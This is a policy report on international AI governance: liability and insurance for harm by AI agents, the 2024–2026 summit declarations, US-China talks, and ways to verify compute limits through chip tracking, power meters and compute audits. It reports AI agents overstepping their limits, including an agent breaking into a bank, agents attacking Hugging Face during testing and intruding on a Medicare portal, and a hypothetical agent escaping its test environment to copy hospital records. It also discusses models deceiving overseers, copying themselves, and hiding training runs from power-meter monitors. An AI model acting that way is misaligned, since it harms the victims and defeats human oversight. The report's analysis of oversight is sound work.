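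The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, acknowledges that delegating work to agents may leave the regulator unable to identify who was responsible for a result. According to Reed and colleagues, the review leaves liability to future reform. If the hotel company had been a British bank, some of its senior managers could already have been personally answerable to the regulator, but the review shows it is unclear how well this accountability will work when agents do the work.

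#### Insurance

A small deployer may not have $10 million. Compulsory insurance deals with this, as it does for car drivers. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a panel in Washington in October discussed a model from the nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy about $500 million of private cover for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, and total liability is capped at about $16 billion. An AI version would make developers pay for their rivals' accidents, which would give them a reason to care about their rivals' safety.

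Insurers would struggle to set the premiums. Suppose 1,000 companies use similar agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. The insurer should expect one claim a year and could charge each company $10,000 plus costs. If the losses are independent, six or more claims in a year would happen only about once in 1,700 years. But if all the agents run on the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer might have no claims for centuries and then $10 billion in claims in a week. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

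Insurance also pays only when someone is liable. Under today's negligence law, the deployer's insurer could defend the claim as successfully as the deployer could. Compulsory insurance would therefore help the bank much more if it were combined with strict liability.

#### Logs and identification

Before the bank can sue, it has to find out whose agent broke in. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating. Victims of other attacks may not have such clues to whose agent was responsible.

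Courts have sometimes assigned liability without knowing which company caused the harm. In 1980 California's supreme court let people injured by the drug DES claim from several manufacturers according to their market shares, because the victims couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, includes market share liability among the existing doctrines relevant to AI. If courts applied it to AI agents, a careful developer with 30% of the market would have to pay 30% of the damages for a break-in by a careless rival's agent.

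Identification would be fairer, but companies have a commercial reason to resist labels, because websites can be expected to block agents that compete with them. Perplexity, for example, had declined to label its assistant's requests in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block them. Criminals will resist labels too. The payments agent, however, was an ordinary commercial product, and the bank would have known whom to call within minutes if the deployer's servers had attached a label that the agent could not alter.

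Logs would then show what the agent had been told to do. This could decide the case, because the taskforce treats autonomous acts and criminal misuse very differently. If a dishonest hotel employee had ordered the break-in, the developer would probably not be liable unless its model was obviously dangerous or it had failed to stop misuse it should have prevented. If the agent had acted unprompted, the developer or deployer would probably be liable. The bank would see the same intrusion either way, and the evidence of who ordered it, if anyone did, is on the defendants' computers. A duty to keep logs should therefore come with a duty to disclose them, and a court should be willing to draw conclusions against a firm that has lost them.

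#### The off switch

Mottley also wants governments to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* confirms that she supported this power. But if Barbados blocked its own residents from using the Californian company's model, the agent would keep running, because it was working for a Spanish company on British servers. Barbados would need the developer to promise to stop an agent anywhere in the world when Barbados asked. A large country might get that promise more easily than a small one. The promise would not help if the deployer ran an open-weights model on its own machines. Someone would also have to notice the intrusion in time, which Services Australia did not.

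## What have governments agreed on frontier AI so far?

Barbados would have a better chance of getting that promise if many governments demanded it together. Governments have negotiated over frontier AI since 2023 and signed several joint texts, but none legally binds developers or sets a shared threshold.

### The promise made in Seoul

Governments came closest to a shared threshold in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models and have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The thresholds would define when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" unless someone took precautions. Examples included a model that gives real help to people making chemical or biological weapons, and one that can escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The United States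 and Britain signed the statement, but China, which took part in the meeting, did not.

At the same summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of their own and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Many of the companies published thresholds, though vague ones, but the governments never did.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from over 100 countries at the AI Action Summit, held in France in February 2025. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, 61 countries, including China and India, signed the statement and called for AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The summit left shared risk thresholds to a side discussion among experts, which the OECD later summarised.

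The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry. A British spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

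No government seems to have formally withdrawn the Seoul promise. But the ministers did not say who would draft the thresholds or how anyone would measure them, and the US administration that signed had left office by the time the proposals were due.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at AI developers, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton.

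Some of the suggested red lines concern uses of AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, which a government can ban without testing any model. Others concern abilities, such as a model being able to copy itself without permission. These are capability thresholds that models are banned from crossing, so they have all the measurement problems of other capability thresholds.

As of 5 December 2026, 26 days before the deadline, governments had no such agreement and no negotiation that could produce one in time. Even on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade, they have agreed only to keep working until 2028.

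### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote a shorter appeal after the summer's break-ins and released it on 21 September 2026 as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office counts 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), since Finland supplied two and the president of the European Commission also signed. The others include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want:

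- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

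The Call is the only text governments signed in 2026 that mentions thresholds. The leaders did not say which abilities they had in mind, who would measure them, or what states could decide once they met. Three weeks before the Call, OpenAI had confirmed its own "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. The Call could be read as making that rating a reason to meet, or as not counting a company's private scale.

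The request for testing before release is sensible, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. More tests in badly isolated environments would create more opportunities for the same accident.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) adds that Italy and Poland did not sign either, and that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or pause. Stubb would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but left its form open because some governments distrust the UN.

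The signatories have little direct power over the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese. But these developers have customers in the signatories' countries, which gives the signatories some influence, and more if they act together.

### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron included companies in the next text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers who signed commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to having some means of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which is when the OpenAI incidents happened.

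Other parts are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise to shut down models can't cover open-weight copies that other people run, and developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards. On incidents, the signatories see value in a common classification and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but exploring a mechanism would not have got OpenAI's warning to Australia any sooner.

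Governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, which could eventually help organisations like the Barbadian bank. They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

The Call contains no threshold. Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so the same model could be acceptable in Norway but not in Canada.

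Published lists differ on who signed on the first day. The Dutch list has nine countries and nine companies. The Canadian government's list, reproduced in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), has six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Both include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Leaders of those same nine countries attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so Dutch officials may have counted everyone there as a signatory. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

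*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the red lines appeal, said the Call lacks enforcement power. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) says the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

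Macron has since argued, in a video message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. This would give Google and Meta a strong reason to sign. But France shares its market with the rest of the EU, so it would probably need to persuade the other members to change EU law.

### Bridgetown and the proposed Manchester Compact

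Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference, he made the weaker request that they begin discussions on a framework.

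The UN chief's proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do all this themselves. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he preferred national systems that use the same terms and produce comparable assessments to a single system for every country.

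The hosts had not sought a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes their closing declaration as a political appeal with no firm funding, and finds no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres proposed a fund to help countries build AI expertise and wants about $3 billion to start with, but the declaration names no donors for it.

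British prime minister Andy Burnham made the latest proposal on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI law, so British developers may not face binding domestic rules for some time.

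The G20 has an advantage over the groups that met in New York and Paris because the United States and China both belong to it. But it usually works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the Compact.

| Text | Supporters | Threshold | Binding? | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Promised but never set | No | China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Mentioned but not defined | No | United States, China, Britain, France |
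| Paris Call, November 2026 | By Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | None | No | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Bridgetown appeal, November 2026 | The UN and Barbados as hosts | None | No | No known US or Chinese commitment |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Britain | None announced | Undecided | Not yet open for signature |

### Washington and Beijing

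The United States objects to international authority over AI more than to talking about it. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. Before Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit that September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His government relies on the voluntary White House Accord at home.

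Xi, by contrast, said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control. China has also been friendlier to international bodies, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Yet it signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call, probably partly because both ask developers to give independent evaluators access to their models. China may also prefer an organisation it helped to design.

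After the September summit, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it expected the next exchange *by* November, while the Chinese text gives the date as *in* November.

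That month, Bessent said the dialogue existed and the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Apparently, neither government had announced by early December that the channel was working or that the November exchange had taken place.

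They also have not said in any detail what the channel is for. InfoCom reported in September that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would qualify under Triolo's description but not under Chan's.

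Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own developers to report serious incidents. The United States has state laws on this but no general federal requirement, so the federal government might have nothing to tell China unless a company volunteered the information or a state passed it on. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says these modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

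### Countries without a frontier developer

Middle powers have organised most of the recent activity. Six countries were on both lists of first signatories in Paris, and all except France had already joined the Call for Control. They don't agree on everything. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanging expertise on risk assessment but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways.

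Low-income countries have very few teams able to respond to AI incidents. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures that rich countries have about 500 such teams, while low-income countries have six. Under any agreement based on sharing warnings, many governments would have nobody to act on the alerts they received.

They may also be unable to rely on other countries' tests. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said models do considerably worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English, testers can't assume it will refuse the same request in a language it learned from much less text. Shared English-language test results would therefore be less useful in Barbados or Kenya than in the UK.

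Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Guterres lent this some support when he said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in an AI discussion. Those countries can now speak in the UN's talks, but the governments and companies that negotiate elsewhere don't have to follow what they say.

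### What developers and their staff have asked for

OpenAI's leaders wanted an international body before most governments did. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. This authority could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposal went further than the Call for Control, whose signatories want only to "explore" an institution and would give it no power to restrict anyone.

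In September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development and stricter safety measures. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* contrasts them with the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to continue at full speed. This disagreement makes it hard to agree on a common pace.

Competition law also makes it harder for developers to coordinate on safety. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption so that developers could discuss it. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company that month, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. A government can solve this problem by imposing the same limit on everyone. Critics are right to ask whether the leading companies would favour limits that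 also make it harder for new rivals to enter, which is a reason for someone other than those companies to write the limits.

### The case against a new international body

American officials object on principle. Kratsios told the Security Council that a good future with AI depends on the independence of nations and the freedom of their citizens, not on bureaucratic management. The United States and China also have a practical reason to object, because each has reason to suspect that a limit would help the other. The United States leads in AI, and McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An institution without these two countries could compare tests and circulate warnings, but it couldn't insist on seeing most frontier models.

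The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch also opposes the idea. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that society is losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that those companies would carry on during the years it took to negotiate a global agreement. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the AI Act and the laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible conduct.

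Spielkamp is probably right about the time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. Over a period that long, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about a hundredfold, even at its slower long-run pace.

He is less convincing about existing law, since neither the AI Act nor the hacking laws clearly covered the Hugging Face attack. Legislators would have to close those gaps first. His proposal also competes less with a new institution than he suggests, because the EU can fine a developer while diplomats negotiate.

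### Steps due in 2027

The steps with legal force are all regional or national.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| January | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Binds large developers |
| 31 January | The six White House Accord companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls | None |
| During the year | Britain seeks the Manchester Compact through the G20 | Undecided |
| During the year | The UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York | None |
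| During the year | Switzerland hosts the next summit in the series that included Seoul | None expected |
| August | Models released in the EU before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Binds their developers |
| 23 November | Guterres's year for developing a framework ends | None |
| 2 December | The EU's rules for most high-risk AI systems apply | Binds developers and users |

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will then be responsible for the UN's part in the framework. Guterres has said he will recommend that the new secretary-general pay special attention to controlling AI.

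## What would a global threshold regime need in order to work?

Under a global threshold regime, states would agree on what level of ability or risk is dangerous, find out when any developer's model reached it, and respond together. The declarations of 2026 did not create such a regime. For one to work, states would have to agree on what to measure, test models in a way that other states accept, learn of incidents, verify that nobody secretly trains or uses a forbidden model, decide what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and enforce that decision.

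### A crossing in 2028

Suppose a regime like this exists by March 2028 and the United States, China and most other countries have joined. Its threshold for biology is a 1.5-fold increase in novices' success at a fixed set of laboratory tasks, compared with the tools of 2021. An American company tests an unreleased model and finds a 1.8-fold increase.

In 2026, a company's evaluation result could lead to no further action, because states have no common threshold. The company would compare the result with its own scale, and a competitor with the same result might use a different baseline and call it acceptable.

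The other members then have to trust the figure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, expect that government institutes would need to recognise each other's results, because the most thorough tests require security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. An institute may get both only for models made in its own country. No group of states has promised to accept one another's results, and some would have reason to doubt them. For example, the main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's has almost $90 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

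Suppose that while the institutes are repeating the test, an agent built on the model escapes its test environment and copies patient records from a hospital in Kenya. Today, the company would have no general federal duty to report this, and Delo points out that the White House Accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators either. Kenya might wait as long as Australia did to find out.

The members also want to know whether the company has stopped work on the model and whether its competitors are training something similar. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisory board, warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. In 2026, foreign governments would have little to rely on besides companies' own reports, satellite images and spies.

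Next, the members must decide what to do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants governments to settle the warning signs and the brakes in advance, since neither side will hold back unless it is confident that the other is doing the same. They would also need a voting rule. Suppose ten national institutes test the model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a crossing and a 70% chance of detecting a real one:

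| Institutes that must find a crossing | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of recognising a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three | 1% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 3% |

Consensus, the usual rule in diplomacy, works badly here. The figures are based on the assumption that the institutes make independent mistakes, which they wouldn't if they all used the same flawed test.

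Finally, the members vote to stop the company from releasing the model or training it further until it has better safeguards. Only the American government can enforce that in California. If it refuses, the others can close their markets to the model or withhold chipmaking equipment. The EU can already restrict a model's sale within its borders, but no wider group of countries has agreed to do this together.

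### What outsiders can see without permission

Of the six tasks, verification depends most on technology that doesn't exist yet. The easiest part is tracking new chips, because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement fails, therefore suggests that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

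The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

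Even a tenth of the missing million would matter. If each chip is as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and runs at 40% of its capacity, 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Smaller groups take longer but are harder to find:

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
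| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 month | Cooling towers or water chillers, unusual for a building this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none below. That limit comes from one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the operators in the study weren't trying to hide their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

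Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

### What needs cooperation on site

Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires letting foreign inspectors or their instruments inside, which governments dislike. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests could be summed up by the number of on-site inspections each would accept per year. Washington wanted at least seven, and Moscow would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries banned tests everywhere except underground, where it was hardest to tell an explosion from an earthquake without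 visiting the site.

A power meter is probably the least intrusive instrument for detecting training runs. During training, chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, typically repeating this cycle about once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce such a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's supply that took two or more readings a second. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

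They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one, varying the amount of work in each step enormously, worked well. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

The false-alarm rate was 0.1% at the stricter setting used for a full day. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,000 data centres would have to investigate about one false alarm a day. Other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would cause more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their percentages are best read as a reason to run a trial.

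Inspectors can check a declared training run in more detail by auditing the site's compute. A site with 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the jobs its operator declares add up to only 6 × 10²⁴, the inspectors ask the operator to account for the remaining 4 × 10²⁴. To check that the declared jobs are genuine, inspectors can rerun randomly chosen stretches of training on a computer they trust, using copies of the model that the operator saved along the way, and compare the results. If the operator falsified 5% of the stretches, rerunning 60 would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

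Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Some exist, but not for this purpose at scale | A chip's maker may have built in a secret way around them |
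| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared jobs | Needs research and new devices | An operator may disguise the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much the chips are doing | Needs research and trusted computers to rerun jobs | Other work can look similar |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward staff who report violations | Could start soon | Few people may know, and all may be loyal |
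| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Spy on suspected projects | In use | Other states may not believe the findings |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would use network taps to record all data entering and leaving a group of chips. Both sides could rely on the record without a processor they both trust. The design is schematic, and the gateway would supply raw evidence but not determine whether a job was allowed.

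*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most of the methods it reviews need years of research before anyone can use them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons can move around and no army wants a rival to examine them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, finds that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing with officials and companies from both countries.

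### How to test a model without seeing its weights

A developer can let foreign testers query its model over the internet without giving them the weights. But the testers can't be sure they are querying the same model the developer sells. They also can't retrain it, which is one of the better ways to uncover a hidden ability.

A cryptographic hash can help with the first problem. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would produce a different code. If the developer publishes the model's hash before the test, inspectors can later check that the model in use has the same hash. They still need a trusted way to calculate it on the developer's machines.

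Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, a data centre that both sides have inspected and that neither controls alone. The developer would send in an encrypted model and the testers their secret tests. Only the agreed results would come out, so the developer would not learn the test questions and the testers would never hold the weights. This could also let China and the United States compare results on biology or hacking without publishing instructions an attacker could use.

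Some chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that versions for AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, whereas frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong is more optimistic, writing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This works for small calculations, but the proofs are still very slow for large models. None of these methods would stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

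### Published weights and falling costs

Suppose the company in the 2028 example obeys the pause, but a competitor has already published the weights of an equally capable model. The members can order the competitor to take the weights down, but they can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

They would also struggle to find the people running those copies. Stored at one byte each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up 405 gigabytes, so they fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100 chips. The strictest current proposal would leave groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Eight chips can also perform 10²¹ operations in less than four days, enough for a good deal of extra training, including training a model to stop refusing requests.

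A threshold that applies only to the first developer therefore has to work before publication. A regime could demand a larger safety margin from developers who plan to publish weights, because they can't correct a mistake afterwards. Once a dangerous model is public, governments can still regulate companies that rent out chips or supply what an attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA. They can also prepare vaccines and patch software. These measures are useful anyway, but they aim to limit the harm after the regime has failed to stop a model from crossing the threshold.

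Falling compute requirements have a similar effect, but more slowly. Drawing on Ho and colleagues' work, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after two years, too few for satellites to find the site reliably, and about 41 after the five years that Harack and colleagues want for building a verification system.

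The most capable models will probably still need huge data centres in 2031, so a regime could keep monitoring them. It would be much harder to keep a fixed ability, such as helping to make a known virus, away from everyone indefinitely. For abilities like that, a threshold mainly provides time to prepare other defences. States could lower the compute threshold every year as the same ability comes to need less compute, but they would then have to monitor many more people.

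### Nuclear inspectors, aviation standards and bank reviews

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to count nuclear material and check that none is missing. This method suits AI chips, which are also expensive objects made in a small number of factories, but not model weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises open only the sites they choose, and they include the United States and China, where an AI regime would most need inspectors.

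Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers civil aviation to nuclear technology as a model, because nuclear technology was secret from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is part of daily life. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Countries that meet the standards accept each other's certificates, so a French inspector doesn't have to re-examine every Brazilian aircraft that lands in Paris. AI testing needs this kind of mutual recognition. But officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, whereas anyone can download a published model. Aviation standards also usually take about two years to agree, and AI agents' abilities change a great deal in that time.

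The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration instead of a treaty. It lists countries that do badly, and banks then avoid them. Wagman, who helped write its standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that it changed behaviour widely because it gave duties to both governments and private firms. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) drew on the FATF and the UN agencies for civil aviation (ICAO) and shipping (IMO) when they proposed certifying whole countries for AI safety. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

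Robert Trager's *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026 describes an AI standards body that would read each country's published laws, so it would not need to send inspectors to companies. It would also get data from the firms that supply computing power. Trager thinks states could set it up within months and that Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did. He notes that the Financial Action Task Force grew from 16 members to 40, and that it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

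This is the easiest of the three models to start with, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, reading a country's laws can't reveal a secret training run. Second, listing works best against countries that depend on other countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but never listed it. The Netherlands could in theory refuse to sell lithography machines to a badly regulated superpower, but would have to be ready for its response.

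A workable regime would probably start with a standards body, add mutual recognition of tests as institutes gain experience, and inspect only the largest data centres.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Government institutes with access to models' inner workings would repeatedly test those above a compute threshold during development. Private auditors would check each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its home state would have to make the developer pause.

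The treaty lets the institutes set the compute threshold. That avoids fixing a number that soon becomes outdated, but it postpones the argument over where to set it. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Most of this builds on work that institutes and developers already do, and a pause would need evidence about a particular model. The treaty would depend on reliable tests, though, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. The treaty would also rely on each state to make its own companies pause. Scholefield and colleagues think the United States and China would both have to join for it to work.

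### An agreement to forestall superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute don't trust tests to give enough warning. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

One proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Llama 3.1 run used 38 times the higher limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This chip limit is consistent with the training limit, since 16 chips running at 40% of capacity would take about five years to reach the banned level. The agreement would also prohibit some research, because better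 methods would otherwise make the limits useless. The United States and China would lead it, and members could respond to violations with sanctions or, eventually, stronger measures.

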